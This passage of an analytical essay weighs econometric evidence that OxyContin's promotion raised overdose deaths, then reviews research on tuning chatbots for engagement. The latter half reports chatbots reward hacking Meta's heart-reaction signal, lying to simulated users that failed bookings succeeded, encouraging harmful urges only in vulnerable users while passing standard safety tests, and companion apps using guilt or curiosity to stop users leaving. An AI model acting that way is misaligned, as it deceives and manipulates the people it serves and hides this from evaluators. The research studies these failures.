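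Very little of this was proved against a company at a contested trial. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson, another opioid maker, to pay $572 million, a judgment mentioned in *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans*, but the state's supreme court overturned it in 2021 on nuisance law grounds. The firmest court findings concern the doctors. Barry Schultz, whose Florida practice appears in Mallinckrodt's chargeback reports as a buyer of its pills, was sentenced to 157 years in 2018 for drug trafficking and manslaughter.

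## What econometric studies show about promotion and overdose deaths

Premise 2 is that the promotion caused harm that would not have happened without it. Sales records cannot settle this, because OxyContin went on sale throughout the United States in January 1996, leaving no region without it for comparison. Other changes at the time could also have raised overdose deaths. Medical bodies were urging doctors to treat pain more aggressively, and some economists think worsening prospects for less educated Americans were driving more of them to drugs. A national graph showing OxyContin sales and overdose deaths rising together is equally consistent with Purdue having started the epidemic and with doctors having changed their minds about pain, in which case they would have prescribed some other opioid if OxyContin had never existed.

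To isolate the effect of promotion, economists needed places where OxyContin's launch was weaker for reasons unrelated to those places' existing overdose risk. Using Purdue's internal documents, they identified two such reasons, state paperwork requirements for opioid prescriptions and local cancer rates.

### The states Purdue's researchers advised it to skip

Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, used freedom of information requests in Florida, Washington and West Virginia to obtain Purdue's launch plan for OxyContin, its yearly budgets and its pre-launch focus-group research. The focus groups, which Groups Plus reported on in 1995, went badly in states with triplicate programs, which required doctors to prescribe the most tightly controlled medicines on a three-copy state form. The doctor kept one copy and the patient took the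 other two to the pharmacy, which sent one to a state agency that looked for irregular prescribing. Five states had such a program when OxyContin went on sale: California (since 1939), Illinois (1961), Idaho (1967), New York (1972) and Texas (1982).

The forms put doctors off partly because they had to buy them, fill in extra details and store the copies for years. In 2001 only 57.6% of Californian doctors requested any, so the rest could not have prescribed OxyContin. The forms also meant an official might question a doctor's judgement, and Groups Plus found that the mere thought of this "created a high level of anxiety". Surgeons and family doctors in New Jersey, which had no program, commonly prescribed Percocet and the related drug Percodan, while most doctors in Texas prescribed drugs of that class fewer than five times a year.

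Groups Plus advised that OxyContin "should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states", because triplicate states would yield too few prescriptions to justify a separate marketing effort. Purdue also seems to have tried to get rid of the triplicate forms. Its 1999 budget set aside $750,000 for a program to influence opioid prescribing rules in the states that used them.

The drug then spread much as the focus groups had predicted. In 2000 the other states received more than two and a half times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states, and a large gap persisted through 2016. The triplicate states of California, Illinois, New York and Texas were among the five states with the fewest OxyContin prescriptions per patient in 1996 under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. Idaho was the one triplicate state not in that group, perhaps because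 it was about to replace its triplicate program.

### The regression, term by term

Alpert and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group. The exposed group here is the 45 states without a triplicate program in 1996, plus Washington, D.C. In slightly compressed notation, their main equation is:

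yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + βₜ × Nₛ + εₛₜ

- yₛₜ is the number of overdose deaths per 100,000 people in state *s* in year *t*.
- αₛ is a constant for each state. It absorbs whatever makes that state's death rate permanently higher or lower than the others', such as a long-standing cocaine trade.
- γₜ is a constant for each year. It absorbs whatever affects every state alike, such as a new national guideline on pain or the change in how death certificates classified overdoses in 1999.
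- Nₛ equals 1 for a state with no triplicate program in 1996 and 0 for a triplicate state. It keeps its 1996 value throughout, even though all five states had dropped their programs by 2004.
- βₜ is the result. It measures how much more the death rate had changed since 1995 in the non-triplicate states than in the triplicate states. The economists set its value for 1995 at zero.
- εₛₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

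The method assumes that without OxyContin the two groups' death rates would have changed in parallel. Nobody can observe that, but the equation allows a partial test because it gives a separate β for every year back to 1983. If the death rates had already been diverging, the estimates before 1996 would show it. They stay close to zero, and most are statistically insignificant.

### A worked example

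The same calculation works by hand with four averages. The figures are overdose deaths per 100,000 people per year.

| | 1991–1995 | 1996–2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-triplicate states | 3.89 | 5.46 | +1.57 |
| Triplicate states | 5.66 | about 5.94 | about +0.28 |
| Difference between the changes | | | about 1.29 |

Three of the four averages come from Alpert and colleagues. The fourth, 5.94, was calculated backward from their published estimate of 1.29, so the table illustrates the method but cannot be used to check the result.

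Difference-in-differences uses the triplicate states' rise of 0.28 deaths per 100,000 to estimate how much the rate would have risen anyway in the non-triplicate states. Subtracting it from the non-triplicate states' rise of 1.57 leaves an extra 1.29. By this estimate, the non-triplicate states would have reached about 4.17 deaths per 100,000 if they had been triplicate states, and their actual rate of 5.46 was 31% higher. Comparing only the later rates would suggest that the triplicate states had the worse drug problem, because their rate was 5.94, while looking only at the non-triplicate states would attribute their whole rise to OxyContin. About 179 million people lived in the non-triplicate states in the early 1990s, so an extra 1.29 per 100,000 is roughly 2,300 deaths a year.

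### How large the effect was

The gap kept growing for two decades. In the table below, the confidence interval is the range of effects that the data do not rule out at the usual 95% standard. The last column gives the estimate after Alpert and colleagues adjusted for age, race, education and population, and allowed for separate trends in each region of the country.

| Period | Extra deaths per 100,000 | 95% confidence interval | Rise over the predicted rate | Extra deaths with controls |
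|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.29 | 0.42 to 2.45 | 31% | 1.23 |
| 2001–2010 | 4.49 | 2.20 to 6.40 | 68% | 3.23 |
| 2011–2017 | 7.81 | 4.02 to 10.44 | 76% | 4.71 |

From 1996 to 2017, the non-triplicate states averaged 12.32 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year, of which 4.21 were due to greater exposure to the launch, by the model's estimate. The paper's headline figure follows from this: these states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths if they had been triplicate states in 1996. For deaths involving opioids, the estimate is 3.16 out of 6.98, or 45%.

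These headline percentages come from the version without controls. With controls, the estimate for 2011 to 2017 is 40% smaller, though still far from zero. Synthetic control, another method, compares each triplicate state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar death rates before 1996. It gives an estimate of 6.9 for the same years, which is closer to the one without controls. The evidence that the effect exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

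Alpert and colleagues also offer a rough extrapolation in which OxyContin explains 79% of the rise in the national overdose death rate since 1996. This figure deserves less weight than their main estimates, which compare places with more and less exposure to OxyContin. The extrapolation requires guessing what would have happened in a country with no OxyContin, and even Texas and Illinois had some.

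None of the figures include the benefit to patients whose pain OxyContin relieved. This does not weaken premise 2, which depends only on there being extra harm, but it means the studies cannot show whether the drug did more harm than good overall.

### Hydrocodone, Michigan and Indiana

Triplicate states might have differed from the rest in ways that had nothing to do with OxyContin, such as having doctors who were warier of opioids or fewer residents who wanted them. If so, they should also have used less hydrocodone, the opioid in Vicodin and a close substitute for oxycodone. Until 2014, most hydrocodone products were in a less restricted legal class, so doctors in triplicate states could prescribe them without the form. From 1997 to 2017, the amount of hydrocodone used per person was nearly identical in the two groups of states, while the amount of oxycodone differed widely.

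Surveys of drug users show the same pattern. People in non-triplicate states were more likely to misuse OxyContin but no more likely to misuse other painkillers as a group.

The gap between triplicate and non-triplicate states was larger for oxycodone as a whole than for OxyContin alone. Among Medicaid patients, prescriptions for other oxycodone products followed the same trend in both groups of states until 1996, then rose faster in the non-triplicate states. Alpert and colleagues interpret this as a side effect of Purdue's promotion of strong opioids in general. A count of deaths from Purdue's own tablets would miss the harm from these additional prescriptions.

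The hydrocodone comparison cannot separate the effect of the paperwork from the effect of the marketing, because both applied to OxyContin and barely, if at all, to hydrocodone. To separate them, the economists looked at Michigan and Indiana, which had started triplicate programs in the late 1980s and dropped them in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch. If the programs had made doctors lastingly cautious, these two states should have resembled Texas and New York. Their doctors were cautious before the launch. In 1995 Michigan's Medicaid program paid for about 10 oxycodone prescriptions per 1,000 patients and Indiana's for 24, compared with 157 in Massachusetts. Yet once OxyContin arrived, both states used it at much higher rates than the triplicate states, and their overdose deaths rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never had a program.

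Alpert and colleagues also looked at the five non-triplicate states where doctors had prescribed the least oxycodone between 1991 and 1995. These states, too, went on to have far more OxyContin and faster growth in deaths than the triplicate states. Having the program in force in 1996, when Purdue was deciding where to send its salespeople, protected states in a way that a history of low oxycodone prescribing did not.

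### Cancer deaths as a measure of exposure

The triplicate design compares whole states, so any other difference between those five states and the rest could distort its results. Arteaga and Barone (2025), in *Republican Support and Economic Hardship*, avoid this problem by comparing places within the same state. Their main subject is how the epidemic changed voting, but the first half of the paper measures its effect on prescriptions and deaths.

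One econometric approach starts from Purdue's 1995 launch plan for OxyContin, which put cancer patients first because their doctors already used opioids, including MS Contin. The 1996 budget aimed for 205,000 prescriptions, all in the cancer market, including 15% of those that doctors were then writing for MS Contin. Purdue expected cancer specialists to start patients on OxyContin and send them back to their family doctors, and it predicted "a comfort that will enable the expansion of use" to patients with other kinds of pain. An arthritis patient in a town with many cancer patients was therefore more likely to have a doctor who knew the drug. Purdue later sent its sales representatives to the heaviest prescribers, so they kept returning to the same towns.

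Arteaga and Barone had no map of those early sales visits, so they used the cancer death rate in 1996 as a stand-in. They calculated it for 625 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a local economy. Their equation is:

y_ct = Σ φ_τ × Cancer_c × 1(year = τ) + αX_ct + γ_c + γ_st + υ_ct

Here y_ct is an outcome such as drug deaths in zone *c* and year *t*, and Cancer_c is the zone's cancer death rate in 1996. The expression 1(year = τ) equals 1 in year τ and 0 otherwise, so each φ_τ measures how strongly the 1996 cancer rate predicts the outcome in that year, compared with 1996. X_ct holds characteristics that change over time, including the zone's current cancer death rate, and γ_c is a constant for each zone. The most useful term is γ_st, a separate constant for every state in every year, which removes anything that affected a whole state at once, such as a triplicate program,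 a crackdown on pain clinics or a statewide recession. υ_ct is the unexplained remainder.

Arteaga and Barone report results for zones whose cancer rates differ by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places typically differ. In 2012, when opioid prescribing peaked, a zone with the higher rate received 0.97 more opioid doses per person (each equivalent to 60 milligrams of morphine), which is 65% of the average at the start of the data. Deaths from prescription opioids that year were higher by 61% of their pre-epidemic average. By 2017, when heroin and fentanyl accounted for more of the deaths, the increase in all drug deaths was 46% of the earlier average. The harm extended beyond the people who died, as applications for federal disability insurance also rose by 12% by 2012.

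Cancer death rates are higher where more people are over 65 and tend to be higher in rural areas, so drug deaths in high-cancer zones might have risen anyway. But zones with high and low cancer rates had similar trends in drug deaths before 1996, and the extra deaths afterwards occurred almost entirely among people under 55. If the result merely reflected older or sicker populations, older people should have made up much of the increase.

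The study also includes placebo tests, which apply the same method where it should find no effect. Each zone's cancer death rate in 1976 did not predict its drug deaths between 1982 and 1995, before OxyContin existed. Death rates from hypertension and from pneumonia, used in place of the 1996 cancer rate, did not predict the later rise in drug deaths. Controlling for smoking, obesity, the supply of doctors, competition from Chinese imports and the spread of industrial robots made little difference to the main result.

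The weakest part of the argument is the claim that Purdue's marketing closely followed cancer rates. The GAO found that Purdue promoted OxyContin for other kinds of pain from the start, and the 1995 Groups Plus research was about non-cancer pain. David Powell, one of Alpert's co-authors, found little evidence in *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* that converting MS Contin prescribers had produced notable geographic differences. But Arteaga and Barone found that zones with similar cancer rates took up OxyContin at different speeds, depending on how much MS Contin their doctors had prescribed in 1994. Purdue's existing network of doctors would explain that pattern more easily than general ill health would.

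Arteaga and Barone's cancer-mortality study and the triplicate-state study have very different weaknesses, but both find no divergence in overdose deaths before 1996 and a growing one afterwards. This agreement is more persuasive than the similar size of their estimates, which Arteaga and Barone note. The similarity in size means little because a standard deviation of cancer mortality and the absence of a state form are not comparable amounts of marketing.

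### Payments to individual doctors

Both designs infer promotion from geography. Since August 2013, the federal Open Payments database has recorded what drug companies spend on meals, travel and gifts for individual doctors, so researchers can now observe some promotion directly. Alpert and colleagues cite two studies of these payments, by Agha and Zeltzer and by Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021), as evidence that promotion to doctors raises prescribing. Arteaga and Barone cite Hadland and colleagues (2019) among the works that connect the growth of OxyContin and the epidemic to marketing. *A Manufactured Tragedy* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, lists Fernandez and Zejcirovic (2018) among studies of promotion's role in the epidemic.

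Payment records are stronger evidence in that they show which doctor a company paid, when and for which drug, but they are weaker evidence about cause. Opioid makers courted the heaviest prescribers, so payments and prescriptions would be linked even if the payments had no effect on prescribing. Comparisons between places have the same problem. Nguyen, Bradford and Simon (2019) found that opioid promotion changed in response to state rules requiring doctors to check a patient's prescription history. This supports the idea that Purdue steered its marketing away from triplicate states, but it also means that a place with little marketing may have few deaths because strict rules reduced both.

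The payment records also start in 2013, seventeen years after OxyContin's launch. By then opioid prescribing had passed its peak and heroin deaths were climbing, so payment studies provide little evidence about how the epidemic began. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that contact with a company changes what a doctor prescribes. Purdue's own marketing analyses supported this claim, and the company described OxyContin in its business plans as "promotional sensitive, specifically with the higher doses", according to a Massachusetts complaint that Alpert and colleagues quote.

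### Objections to the triplicate study

The five triplicate states are a small comparison group, and four of them are among the largest in the country. Ordinary statistical formulas understate the uncertainty when a group is this small, so Alpert and colleagues used a resampling method that gives wider confidence intervals. They also ran a permutation test, repeatedly treating five other states as the triplicate ones and recalculating the result. No other set of five matched the real triplicate states' slow growth in deaths in all three periods. Before 1996, growth in the real five had been near the middle of the range.

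State size does not seem to explain the result either. When the economists compared the four big triplicate states with only the four biggest others (Florida, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan), the estimated effect for the first five years more than doubled. Comparing them with only states that had some other kind of prescription monitoring in 1996 also gave larger estimates, but it left so few states that the confidence intervals for the first two periods included zero. Idaho does not fit the pattern well, because it took up a fair amount of OxyContin and still had slow growth in deaths. The economists guess that more of its demand came from genuine patients, which is possible. Idaho has only about 1.1 million people, so it barely affects a result that weights states by population.

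A more serious gap is that Alpert and colleagues had no state-level data on Purdue's early marketing spending, so they could not confirm that the company followed its researchers' advice. Their nearest substitute is Open Payments, which shows that doctors in non-triplicate states received 44% to 71% more in OxyContin payments per resident in each year from 2013 to 2016. This is consistent with a lasting difference in marketing, but those doctors also prescribed more by then, and the higher prescribing may have led to the payments.

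It is also unclear which states Purdue counted as triplicate states. Arteaga and Barone argue that the industry may have used a different list from the economists', and one Purdue document refers to "nine triplicate states". Alpert and colleagues think that document may have been counting states with any paper-based system. If Purdue also limited its marketing in those other states, the study's exposed group includes some lightly marketed states, and the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

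Even with perfect spending data, it would be hard to separate the effect of the marketing from that of the launch. The triplicate forms discouraged doctors from prescribing OxyContin and also discouraged Purdue from promoting it. Michigan and Indiana show that past experience with a triplicate program gave no protection, but they can't show what would have happened if Purdue had sent its full sales force into Texas in 1996 while the forms were still in use. The paperwork alone might have kept Texas doctors from taking up the drug, and doctors who didn't start prescribing it in the 1990s may have been slow to start later.

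The best evidence that the triplicate forms were not the only obstacle is that Medicaid records show no jump in prescribing when the states abolished them between 1997 and 2004. Purdue's focus on heavy prescribers would explain this, because few of them were in triplicate states. But so would the bad publicity that OxyContin had attracted by then, which made it harder to win over new doctors anywhere. The studies therefore give strong support to the claim that the launch and its promotion *together* caused many extra deaths, and moderate support to the claim that promotion was the larger part. The data cannot rule out that a new, easily crushed, high-dose tablet would have done most of this damage without a sales force, though that would leave unexplained why Purdue paid so many people to sell it. A company running A/B tests on a chatbot could separate the effects of the product and its promotion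 by changing one feature at a time.

### Despair as a rival explanation

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton argued that deaths from suicide, alcohol and drug overdose, which they called "deaths of despair", were all rising because the economic and social position of many Americans was getting worse. On this account, opioids were just the means available, and marketing had little effect except on which brand people used.

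If despair explained the gap between the two groups of states, suicides and alcohol deaths should have followed the same pattern as overdoses. Alpert and colleagues found that suicides were rising faster in the non-triplicate states, but that trend began well before 1996 and continued unchanged. Once the economists removed these older trends, neither suicides nor alcohol-related liver deaths diverged as overdoses did. Arteaga and Barone likewise found that their measure of exposure did not predict suicides before or after the launch.

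Despair may still have determined who was most vulnerable. In *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, Powell extended the triplicate comparison to 2020 and split it by education. Greater exposure to OxyContin's launch added 13.5 overdose deaths per 100,000 a year among adults over 25 who had never attended college, and 2.7 among those who had. In the triplicate states, the gap in overdose deaths between the two educational groups hardly grew until fentanyl arrived. Both groups of states had hardship, but for most of the period the gap widened mainly where OxyContin was plentiful. Powell thinks supply and demand probably worked together. This is compatible with premise 2, since a product can cause extra deaths by reaching people who were already struggling.

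### The crush-resistant tablet of 2010

Purdue pleaded guilty in May 2007 and applied for approval of its crush-resistant OxyContin less than six months later. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* links the company's renewed interest in such tablets to a stricter climate at the FDA. The new tablet replaced the old one in August 2010. Most research finds that it reduced misuse of OxyContin, but researchers disagree about what the drug's users did next.

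Heroin death rates quadrupled between 2010 and 2013. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), whose work Arteaga and Barone summarise, found no fall in the combined death rate from heroin and other opioids over those years, which suggests that heroin deaths replaced the ones prevented by the new crush-resistant OxyContin tablet. They dated the turn in heroin deaths to August 2010, the month the tablet was introduced. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) found that heroin deaths rose most in states where more people had misused OxyContin before the change. On this account, people who could no longer crush their tablets switched to heroin, and deaths rose again in the same places when dealers began mixing fentanyl into heroin a few years later. The triplicate comparison fits this sequence. Until 2010, the non-triplicate states' extra deaths came almost entirely from the class of drugs that includes oxycodone.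 A gap in heroin deaths opened after 2010, although it was not statistically significant, and a sharp gap in deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs appeared from 2014.

Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, dispute that users switched directly from OxyContin to heroin. They used the federal record of every pain pill sold from 2006 to 2014, which earlier researchers lacked and the Washington Post had obtained through a court order. OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or about 20% by strength. Most of the rest was generic oxycodone, which people could still crush. Zhang and Guth calculate that generic oxycodone replaced about 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in cities with high OxyContin misuse. They also found that heroin deaths later rose where generic oxycodone had been common, rather than where OxyContin had been. In a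 city with exposure to generic oxycodone one standard deviation higher, heroin deaths rose by 40.8% of the 2009 level by 2012. When Zhang and Guth left generic oxycodone out of their equations, they reproduced the earlier researchers' result, which suggests that those researchers had attributed to OxyContin an effect partly caused by its substitutes.

This is a strong criticism of the claim that OxyContin users went straight to heroin. The timing also supports it, because the increase in heroin deaths in Zhang and Guth's equations did not become statistically significant until 2012. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence as mixed and cites research that dates the move to heroin to before 2010.

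It weakens premise 2 less. Zhang and Guth themselves say Purdue's marketing set off the prescription opioid crisis, and the triplicate study found that promoting OxyContin also raised the use of other oxycodone products. Some of the generic pills were direct copies of OxyContin that two rival companies sold during a patent dispute and withdrew by March 2007. Treating generic oxycodone as a separate cause therefore understates the effect of the original promotion, even if Purdue no longer made most of the pills.

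The two sides agree more about total deaths than their titles suggest. Evans and his co-authors found no fall in combined deaths, and Zhang and Guth found that the new tablet had no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths. By 2010 OxyContin had been on sale for fourteen years and many people were already dependent on opioids. No company besides Purdue sold an abuse-deterrent oxycodone pill until 2016. If OxyContin had been crush-resistant in 1996, far fewer people would have been looking for a substitute.

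## How engagement becomes a target in chatbot design

Purdue used its data to choose which doctors to visit, but its tablets were the same for everyone. A chatbot company can use its data to change the product, sometimes within a day. Premise 4 is that some companies tune their chatbots, or choose which versions to release, using metrics similar to the prescription counts that set opioid sales bonuses. Premise 5 is that this tuning increases harmful use. The evidence for premise 4 is fairly direct, because researchers at two companies have published tests on their own users. Most of the experimental evidence for premise 5 comes from simulations.

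*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that helps to distinguish the two premises. A system has an incentive toward a behaviour if the behaviour increases the system's reward in training. Even then, the system may never learn the behaviour, and the behaviour may do no harm.

### Where a metric can enter

The simplest way for engagement to become a target is through A/B testing, because a company can release the version that holds users longer without understanding why it does. One version may win because it answers faster, and another because it sends messages begging users to stay. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that on Chai, a companion app, delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them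 by 6%. A company that wanted longer conversations could start by buying faster computers, which would also benefit users.

A metric can also become a target through training. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a large collection of documents, then to imitate examples of good answers. Later, in preference training, the model learns to produce answers that people prefer. Paid annotators following written guidelines have usually supplied those preferences. A user-feedback reward adds the reactions of ordinary users, which are free, plentiful and in some ways better informed, since users know what they wanted. But users react immediately, before they have found out whether the advice was good.

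Finally, a company can change the features around the model. Memory carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next, a persona gives the chatbot a name and a character, a follow-up question invites another message, and a notification prompts the user to return. All of these can help people. A chatbot that remembers a nut allergy gives better recipes, but its user also has more to lose by switching to a rival. A reply to a follow-up question adds to the message count whether the question clears up a vague request or merely prolongs the chat.

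### A reward with two terms

The effect of user approval on training is easiest to see in a reward with two terms:

reward = quality + *w* × approval

Quality is how highly an expert would rate the answer, approval is how likely the user is to react well, and *w* is the weight the company puts on approval. Suppose a woman asks whether to put her savings into a café that will probably fail. A frank answer explains that the rent is higher than the café's likely revenue, while a flattering one praises her courage. The scores below are invented.

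| Answer | Quality | Approval from a confident user | Approval from a user desperate for reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For the confident user, the frank answer scores higher when *w* is 0.3 (0.92 to 0.77), and the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is 1 (1.4 to 1.2). The two answers score equally when *w* is 0.6. For the user desperate for reassurance, they score equally at 0.375, because she likes the frank answer less. If the company sets *w* at 0.5 and the model can tell the two users apart, training favours frankness toward the confident user and flattery toward the desperate one, even if nobody at the company wants this.

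The weight changes which answer wins only when the best answer differs from the one users approve of most. When someone asks how long to boil an egg, the two are usually the same. Approval is therefore a useful signal overall, but its failures can be hard to find in an average.

### Meta's test of heart reactions

Meta ran something close to this formula on a live product. People who use its Meta AI chatbot can press on a message and leave a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a scoring model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted Love reactions. (They applied each score to its own set of prompts instead of adding all three for every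 answer.)

The researchers chose hearts as the reward partly because hearts correlated with retention. Among new users, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers did not train the model on retention itself.

Each of the three versions answered at least a million prompts from real users, who were randomly assigned to a version. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a separate test.

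| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise was from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 messages. Safety scores fell in both tuned versions. The scoring model sometimes marked down justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The tuned chatbots became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users are perhaps more likely to be lonely or upset.

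But the tuned versions were also more prone to ending conversations. They produced about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight sometimes replied "Bye!" repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so the model had learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. Han and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The result complicates any simple version of premise 5. The harm depends on which reaction a company rewards, and here a user-feedback reward made the chatbot both less helpful and less likely to prolong conversations.

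### Chai's tests of longer conversations

Irvine and colleagues at Chai, whose app had millions of daily users, rewarded conversation length directly. They wrote that engagement and entertainment were the critical properties to optimize in a social chatbot. For each message, their chatbot drafted four replies, a smaller model scored how likely each was to keep the user talking, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model trained further on novels, was primitive by 2026 standards, but the method would work with any model and doesn't require retraining it.

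The researchers trained the scoring model on old conversations, labelling the last reply or two before a user left as unengaging and all earlier replies as engaging. With 12 million examples, the model made conversations 51% longer than they were without it. The largest gain in the paper is 70%. A scoring model that predicted the top user rating, four stars, lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error.

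A thirty-day test on new users compared three targets.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that users disliked increased retention twice as much as prolonging the conversation did, but barely lengthened chats. "Engagement" is therefore too vague a term for what a company optimizes. Retention looks closer than conversation length to what users wanted, though people also return to things they regret. Chai's researchers continued to use time as a metric as well. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user and uses this measure to compare chatbots in A/B tests.

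By Chai's own account, premise 4 is true of the company. Its experiments provide no evidence about premise 5, because the researchers measured conversation length, retention, ratings and requests for new replies, but not whether anyone was better or worse off.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for harm from training a chatbot on user feedback. They used simulated users so that no real person would be harmed. This is the research behind the Live Science report on chatbots that exploited rare vulnerable users. The main experiments started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those reactions and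 repeated the cycle several times.

In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as if it were a therapist about urges such as taking drugs. They approved of replies that encouraged these urges, and within a few rounds the chatbot was giving such replies.

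Not every user would realistically reward such replies, so the researchers then had only 2% of the therapy users do so. These users' background text implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% came across as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. The café example shows the same pattern, with one weight producing different answers for different users. The researchers got similar results when the text did not call the 2% gullible, and harmful behaviour also emerged when they trained Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

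Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. Scores often stayed the same after training on thumbs up, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they did not differ from the original model's. Ordinary safety training did not help much. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, the chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although its test scores improved. Using another model to filter out bad conversations before training often helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

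The researchers built the simulated users to approve of bad advice, so it is unsurprising that training on their approval produced it. The reward also contained no term for quality, which makes it far more extreme than Meta's. The study therefore can't predict how often a commercial chatbot would behave like this. The 2% result is harder to dismiss, because it requires only a small minority of real users to approve of something that is bad for them. It also resembles opioid sales, where bonuses on volume led representatives to the worst prescribers without anyone having to look for bad doctors.

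### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Rewarding a model for persuading an audience raises a related problem, although persuading people is not the same as keeping them in a conversation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A third model simulated twenty people choosing between pairs of texts, and El and Zou trained Qwen and Llama on the chosen texts. They then used another model to check the texts for false product claims, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

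These problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, refers to a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. But Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts had also become more popular.

The link between winning and deceiving is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. In sales, Qwen's win rate rose by at most half a percentage point, yet the share of its pitches with false claims rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%. Something about the extra training may have made the model less factual, whether or not the audience rewarded that. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help settle this.

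The simulated audience's preferences seem to have partly matched those of real people. El and Zou showed human participants 925 pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Products on sale show some of the behaviour one would expect from engagement tuning. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, then looked for replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there.

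| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Flourish scored zero, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Its score shows that a companion chatbot does not have to discourage users from leaving.

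The audit cannot show why the other apps behaved as they did. Chai, whose researchers have published their methods for lengthening conversations, had the lowest rate of the five ordinary commercial apps, the opposite of what premise 5 would suggest. The replies could come from characters that users created, as many on Character.ai are, or from dramatic partings in the fiction a model was trained on. To find out whether a company selected for these replies, someone would have to look at its training data and test results.

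The researchers then tested the tactics. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for fifteen minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply. Those who received a neutral farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent an average of 0.23 messages, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for those told "But before you go, I want to say one more thing". The effects were smaller when the chatbot pleaded with users or pretended to grab their arm. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of the continued conversations, three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

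An extra minute of chat does little harm, if any. A further experiment raises a larger concern, that retention may not alert companies to bad design. People who read an exchange in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm were much more inclined to quit the app than those who read a neutral farewell (74 versus 46 on a 100-point scale). The curiosity hook, which had kept people longest, produced no such increase. If people act as they say they would, a company that chose tactics by how many users returned would drop the crude ones and keep the curiosity hook.

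### Whether approval is what makes chatbots sycophantic

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, describes sycophancy as the predictable result of rewarding affirmation and cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates. The best known of these is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. If this explanation is right, a chatbot's sycophancy is some evidence that its training rewarded approval.

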